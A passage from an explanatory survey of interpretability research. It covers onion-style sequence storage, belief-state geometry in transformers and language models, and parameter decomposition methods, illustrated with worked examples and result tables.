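With $\gamma$ below one half, the current token outweighs all the later ones combined, even if they are all the same. But no single dot product can show whether the third token is Q, because changing the first token alters the dot product 6.25 times as much as making the same change to the third.

### Which edits change the sequence

To test the scheme, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace a token in the stored sequence by editing $h$. Two edits used a variant of distributed alignment search to copy a subspace from a run on another sequence. The third added the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for the position. In the example, changing the last Q to P means adding $0.16\,(p - q)$. The result, $q + 0.56\,p$, decodes as Q, P, P. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each edit.

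| Entries in the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of neighbours | Scaled token vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

All these networks could do the task. The smallest repeated 95% of sequences correctly, the next 97%, and the others practically all of them.

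The scaled edit also works in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't establish onion storage. The case for onion storage in the small networks also depends on the failure of the other two edits and on attempts to read the sequence from $h$. When $h$ had 64 entries, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and a small nonlinear network 4%, while a probe that peeled off tokens in order recovered it 97% of the time.

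Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this scheme because they lack room for a separate direction for every token at every position. Their control experiment is evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When they trained networks with 64 entries without feeding the outputs back, the networks still repeated every sequence, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. A linear code therefore fits into 64 entries. The feedback matters too, because a network can't remove a token without it.

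Direction, as well as length, may mark a token's position. The scaled edit uses a separate scale for each entry of the vector. If a token's vector starts as (1, 1) and its two entries are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.25 at each position, it turns from 45 degrees to 27 and then 14 as it gets shorter. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found this kind of rotation in a recurrent network that repeats English words sound by sound. For edits that turned a real word into a made-up one, a formula with both shrinking and rotation succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the original onion formula and at most 17% for separate subspaces. They studied only one trained network, so vectors in other networks may not rotate in the same way.

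### Adding without scaling

The onion networks are a clear counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis. They use the fact that the third token is Q, yet no direction represents it. They are a more serious counterexample than the ring of weekdays, which can still meet Chris Olah's conditions that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. An onion representation meets only the first condition, because making the vector for Q 2.5 times as long moves Q one position earlier instead of making it more intense.

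The vector $1.16\,q + 0.4\,p$ still fits the linear-feature equation because it is a sum of two fixed directions with non-negative strengths. An SAE could rebuild it with two atoms labelled "contains Q" and "contains P". But the strength 1.16 encodes Q's positions, 1 and 3. With three positions, the strength of Q can take eight values from 0 to 1.56, one for each set of positions Q might occupy.

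A sum of structured functions describes this better. With one function per position, $f_j(\text{token}) = \gamma^{\,j-1} e(\text{token})$, the terms are exactly the variables that the task requires. But the sum isn't sparse, because every position is active, and all the functions use the same directions. Bhalla and colleagues' guarantee for SAEs requires nearly perpendicular atoms, but the atoms for Q at positions 1 and 3 would be identical. Block featurizers would have the same problem, since no block belongs to one position. The structured account can therefore describe the code, but the methods built on that account probably wouldn't find the code. Recovering the terms also requires knowing the order in which to subtract them, which is not part of either account.

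It's unclear whether large language models store anything this way. Csordás and colleagues think transformers might, because they also have to fit many features into limited space, but they haven't tested this. Peeling suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, but a transformer has less need for it because attention can return to earlier tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes attention heads that write a token's position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. The length of what they write is only weakly related to the position.

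### Probabilities as points in a triangle

The repeat task requires a network to store facts it has seen, but predicting uncertain data also requires it to keep track of possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models* in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities.

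Someone who sees only the tokens can predict best by keeping a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state* $\eta$. After a token $x$, Bayes' rule turns it into

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} .$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a model in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which equals the probability of seeing $x$.

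The main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and each state mostly emits its own token. Before any token appears, each state has probability 1/3. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next token is B. The chance of emitting B and ending up in the second state is 0.765 from the second state and 0.0425 from either of the others.

The second entry of $\eta\,T^{(B)}$ is therefore $0.85 \times 0.0425 + 0.075 \times 0.765 + 0.075 \times 0.0425 = 0.097$. The same calculation gives 0.058 for the first state and 0.009 for the third. The three entries add up to 0.163 before rounding, so B had a 16% chance of appearing. Dividing by this total gives the new belief state, (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), so the second state is now the most likely.

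Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. The next token does the same to that copy, and repeating this produces a fractal.

The transformer had four layers and 64 dimensions, and was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its final-layer activations to the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the pairing between activations and beliefs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

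Mess3 can't be used to show that the network stores more than its next-token prediction. Each token's probability is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the matching state, so the token probabilities and the state probabilities contain the same information. A second process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities, and the network represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

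### What the fractal shows about linear features

Despite its complicated shape, the fractal fits the linear-feature account quite well. If the corners of the triangle correspond to vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activation contains

$$\eta_1 a_1 + \eta_2 a_2 + \eta_3 a_3 ,$$

with one fixed direction per hidden state and its probability as the strength. The fractal only shows which combinations of strengths occur. Two parts of the account do fail, because all three strengths are nearly always positive and they have to add up to 1. It's therefore natural to treat the belief state as one feature with two coordinates. But the triangle is flat, so this is evidence for multi-dimensional features and not for curved ones.

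The task didn't force the network to use a linear code. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They didn't test whether their own networks compute Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes up that question and interprets attention as moving information within the triangle to build up the belief state.

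Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, and a network would soon run out of dimensions if it represented a probability for every combination. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Representing beliefs about all combinations of hidden states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but representing beliefs about each process separately takes only two dimensions per process, or ten in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

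This supports the assumption, common to both accounts, that an activation is a sum of parts. Each part is a plane, as block featurizers assume, but all five are always active, so the experiment doesn't test sparsity. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about different processes depend on one another. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, even though this made their predictions worse. They added more only later.

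### From trained-to-task networks to language models

These transformers were trained only on data from one artificial source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave similar data to six open language models that had not been trained on it. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

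Some of that accuracy comes from simple memory of recent letters. When the researchers used sequences of independent letters, the activations were still surprisingly good predictors of the beliefs those letters would have implied for three of the four kinds of process. But sequences from the real process usually gave a higher $R^2$, and the gap tended to be larger where the theory said it should be. The models' predictions were also far from ideal. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

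Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved to those that the new belief implied, while an unrelated belief had no such effect. This shows that the models use information in that subspace, but they may use only the part that determines the next letter. The results carry over to large models, but so far under favourable conditions, because the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well.

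### Curves of means and spreads

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a less linear representation. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on one curve, and activations for different standard deviations lay on another.

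The task doesn't require a curve. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of a number $n$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n^2 ,$$

and a language model's output scores are such logarithms. A network could therefore use two fixed directions, with $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ as the strengths. For a fixed $\sigma$, the means would then lie on a straight line, and the point halfway between 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with the same spread. When Sarfati and colleagues steered the last layer along the straight line between the two averages, the mean did reach 500, but the distribution became much wider. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

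They conclude that a single direction is often an inadequate description, and the steering results support this. But the curve could still lie inside a larger linear code. In Shai and colleagues' triangle, the point halfway between two corners means "either of these". Similarly, the point halfway between a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 would mean "either 300 or 700". If each distribution has a standard deviation of 100, this mixture has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. The normal distributions with means between 300 and 700 would then have to lie off the straight line, forming a curve. An output with separate peaks at 300 and 700 would support this explanation, and one broad peak at 500 would count against it.

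Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for a new pair of mean and standard deviation by adding the shifts along the two curves, but the predictions missed the true positions. This isn't surprising, because the strength $\mu/\sigma^2$ in the formula depends on both quantities. A structured description needs one function of both inputs here, and a method that looks for separate features for mean and standard deviation would wrongly split that function.

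The model also doesn't behave like the simplest ideal observer, a Bayesian who assumes one unchanging distribution. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched the mean to 700, and the model's predictions soon followed. The simplest observer would still expect about 392 after 300 more numbers. A Bayesian observer who allowed for sudden changes would adapt faster, so the result doesn't rule out Bayesian updating in general.

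### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

All these prompts were artificial. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles like these in Gemma 2 9B's activations on web text. He grouped SAE atoms with related directions and found 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. Atoms that tile a region could produce the same shape, so he tested whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single atom did. It did for five of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three groups of randomly chosen atoms. The test somewhat favours the shape, because a position in a triangle has two free coordinates, while an atom's strength is a single number.

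Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson steered the model towards its corners, which seemed to stand for first-, second- and third-person text. It scored 0.42, while the random groups scored at most 0.36. But this group had passed the prediction test near the corners and failed it in the interior, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson also couldn't check the shapes he found against correct belief states, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text.

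## Sparse functions in the weights instead of features in activations

A network computes its activations using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2025, researchers first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire have tried to split the weights into parts instead of the activations. They assume a different kind of sparsity, in which a network's weights hold many computations and any one input needs only a few of them. These sparse units are also functions, but they turn one activation into another, for example by moving a weekday two places around its ring, whereas a structured function turns a few coordinates into a point in activation space.

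### Structure in the data and structure in the network

Two networks can have identical activations at some layer, where the days of the week form a ring. The next layer might move each day two places around the ring in one network and only detect weekends in the other. A method that uses only those activations must find the same features in both networks, although the networks compute different things with them.

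*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Goodfire quotes one of its researchers as saying that dictionary methods reveal more about the dataset than about the computations. GPT-2 fits this concern, since its activations contain a ring of weekdays although it can't do weekday arithmetic. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a great deal of information present in activations.

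In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, its defender agrees that this argument is not conclusive. It applies to activations on their own, and researchers can also intervene on them to test what a network uses, though they first have to guess which structure to change. Weights have the opposite limitation, because we learn little from a matrix that separates A from B until we know what A and B are. Parameter decomposition therefore still has to run the network on real inputs.

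### Three requirements for a component

A weight matrix $W$ maps an activation $x$ to $Wx$. The simplest matrix has the form $uv^{\top}$. It takes the dot product of $x$ with $v$ and multiplies $u$ by the result. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of matrices of this form that add up to it.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all the weights as one long list $\theta$ and write it as a sum of components $P_c$, each as long as $\theta$. Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements:

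- *Faithfulness.* The components must add up to the original weights, so training lowers the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- *Minimality.* For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the $k$ most influential components to get new weights $\kappa(x)$, and training lowers the difference $D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$ between the two networks' outputs.
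- *Simplicity.* Training lowers $\sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$, where $p$ is less than 1 and the $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$. A matrix has as many nonzero singular values as its rank, so this favours components with low rank in few layers.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

### Taking the pentagon apart

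Braun and colleagues tested the method on the small network that arranges five features in a pentagon, from the 2022 superposition experiments. Its matrix $W$ has one column $w_i$ per feature. The expected components are five rank-one matrices that add up to $W$, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the columns have length 1 and only the second feature is present, at strength 0.8, so the hidden vector is $0.8\,w_2$. In the full network, the dot products of this vector with the columns are 0.8 for the second feature, 0.25 for each of its two neighbours and −0.65 for the other two. A sufficiently negative offset and the ReLU then set all but the first to zero. With only the second component, the dot products are 0.8 and four zeros, which lead to the same output, so one component is enough for this input. Standard matrix factorizations could not find all five components,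 because $W$ has rank 2 and they return at most two parts.

The method found the true columns. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the true columns and their closest matches, and the ratio of their lengths. It also includes results for a larger network and for the later stochastic method.

| Network | Attribution-based: similarity | Attribution-based: length | Stochastic: similarity | Stochastic: length |
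|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The attribution-based components were about 10% too short in the smaller network, and the researchers had to tune the settings extensively to get them.

### Removing components at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed the method to fix three problems. Each component was as large as the whole network, users had to choose $k$ in advance, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely.

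The stochastic method writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents*, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$, and allows more of them than the rank of the matrix. The rank-one form saves a great deal of memory, because a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers to store, while the full matrix contains about 590,000.

Small trained networks replace the choice of $k$. For each input, they predict the *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent, from 0 (the network's output doesn't depend on it) to 1 (the network needs all of it). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

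$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, one with importance 0.95 may lose up to 5%, and one with importance 0 may end up at any strength. If $W'$ stands for the weights after this step, the loss is

$$\lVert W - \textstyle\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta_1\, D\big(f_{W'}(x), f_W(x)\big) \;+\; \beta_3 \sum_c g_c(x)^p ,$$

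plus a version of the middle term (with its own weight, $\beta_2$) that changes one layer at a time. The last term matters because otherwise the method could declare every subcomponent fully important and never remove anything.

Random strengths make the test stricter than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Two subcomponents that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both does not.

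### A rotation as one unit

Proponents think this approach avoids the question of whether a feature is one direction or many. Suppose a layer moves each weekday two places around the ring, using a matrix $R$ that rotates the plane by 103 degrees. With $u$ and $v$ as the axes of the plane,

$$R = (Ru)\,u^{\top} + (Rv)\,v^{\top}.$$

Every day needs both parts except Monday, which lies exactly on $u$. Because the parts are nearly always important together, they belong to one component of rank 2. If the days lay on a sphere, the component would have rank 3 but still be one unit.

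The alternative would be to split $R$ into one part per day, like the tiles of an SAE. If $d_k$ is the direction of day $k$, the seven parts $\tfrac27 (Rd_k)\,d_k^{\top}$ also add up to $R$. But the Wednesday part alone turns Wednesday into a Friday at only two-sevenths of its proper length. Making every part 3.5 times as large would fix this, but the parts would then add up to $3.5R$. Braun and colleagues argue that faithfulness rules out this kind of splitting, but an eighth part equal to $-2.5R$, which isn't needed for any input, would restore the sum. The stochastic method rules this out too, since it would switch on the eighth part and the other days' parts at random strengths and make the output for Wednesday wrong.

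Bushnaq and colleagues tested the idea by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the pentagon network. A dictionary method could use a separate unit for each of the five features passing through it. The stochastic method used two subcomponents, equal to the rank of the matrix, while the attribution-based method failed on this network. This is a good test of whether the number of units depends on the network or the data, but neither paper tried a curved feature.

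This approach also works when different layers use a feature differently, because it doesn't require deciding whether the ring is one feature or two. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that the features a model computes with don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

However, a fixed matrix can rotate a day only by a fixed amount. To add two numbers on a dial, a network has to combine two angles, and Llama does this with neurons that multiply two readings. A decomposition of the weights can list what those neurons read and where they write, but it doesn't explain the multiplication.

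### A whole language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the fullest results on a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices.

Their version of the method adds two losses. The first uses an adversary to search for the most damaging removals, because random removals seldom include the worst case. The second discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important on $n$ tokens, this penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. Splitting the jobs therefore lowers the penalty, from 9,967 units for one subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens to a total of 8,969 for two that are important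 on 500 each.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text using different parts of its weights. The last column shows the point in its original training when the model predicted text equally well.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
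| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The losses look close, but the last column shows that the 205 subcomponents leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

Many subcomponents had recognizable roles. For example, in the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens. They work across several attention heads, and removing their interaction destroyed this attention in all the heads that had shown it. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

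The researchers also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon. When they changed the direction it writes to, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked an unusually favourable case.

Researchers have applied related methods to larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) covers models up to Qwen3.5-27B and reports smaller circuits than learned replacements give at the same accuracy. Each of its units has few connections, which is a different kind of sparsity from needing few units per input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by what it reads, what it writes and when it is important, which relates the weights back to activations.

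### True components and convenient ones

A decomposition can reproduce a model's outputs without describing how the model works. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each text gets an invented component that produces the right output on its own, and one further component makes the total equal the original weights. Each text then needs only one component, but the decomposition is a lookup table. It fails when the supposedly unimportant components can be added back at any strength.

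The same problem appears in the study of single predictions. After an opening angle bracket and the letters "u" and "v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A circuit of 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket correctly when all the others are turned off, but fails against the adversary. For the same prediction after "u" alone, a circuit trained against the adversary needed 162 subcomponents.

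The best evidence that the components come from the network is that the number in use hardly depends on the number available. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use (on a stricter count than the earlier 10,000). Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, used nearly every unit they had. A reply in the discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also points out that a network can't have more circuits than weights, whereas activations can hold more features than dimensions.

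Even when the number of components is stable, the components themselves can differ between runs. Across runs with different random starts, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, and whole subcomponents only 0.28. Transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81. Some disagreement is harmless, since any two perpendicular axes split a rotation equally well. Grouping subcomponents into full components should remove this harmless disagreement, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. This may be because the researchers didn't tune the grouping carefully. They also suspect that many equally good decompositions exist, in which case there is no single correct list of components to find.

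It can be unclear how to decompose even a small network. In one, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and the researchers didn't know beforehand how its output matrix should divide. The attribution-based method found 100 components, one per function, while the stochastic method found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the second answer and attribute the first to a poor choice of $k$. But the stochastic method also split the matrix into roughly 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too strong. The 2026 team traced most of that splitting to a technical flaw that allowed slightly negative strengths, so the single component now looks better supported.

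### Cost, settings and the choice of a cutoff

In an online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. The compute it requires may still be a problem. A single transformer now predicts the importance of all the subcomponents. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also processes the text in both directions, so it can use later words that are unavailable to the model.

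Each new model also requires retuning about six settings. The penalty on importance is among the most sensitive. A penalty that is too strong degrades the outputs, while one that is too weak leaves too many subcomponents active.

Researchers must also choose how strong to make the adversary. After 20 search steps, its removals changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure that is 0 for identical predictions. After 320 steps, the change was 40. A decomposition shouldn't have to resist the adversary perfectly, because superposition makes unused circuits interfere slightly. Suppose 50 unused circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals across a batch of texts when they evaluate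 a decomposition. They acknowledge that they don't know how much resistance is enough.

This approach still relies on sparsity, but of computations instead of features. The researchers assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it couldn't be split into parts. A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubts that transformers are sparse in this way. The method can at least detect mechanisms that aren't sparse. The identity matrix stayed active on practically every input, and the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are important on 97% and almost 100% of tokens.

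The figure of 205 per token is less informative because it depends partly on the penalty on importance. The researchers acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest predicting a range of cutoffs instead of one. That would also allow a better test of sparsity. If the model's predictions improved quickly up to some number of subcomponents and hardly at all beyond it, the network would really be using only that many. If they kept improving gradually, the number would mostly reflect how much error the researchers were willing to accept.
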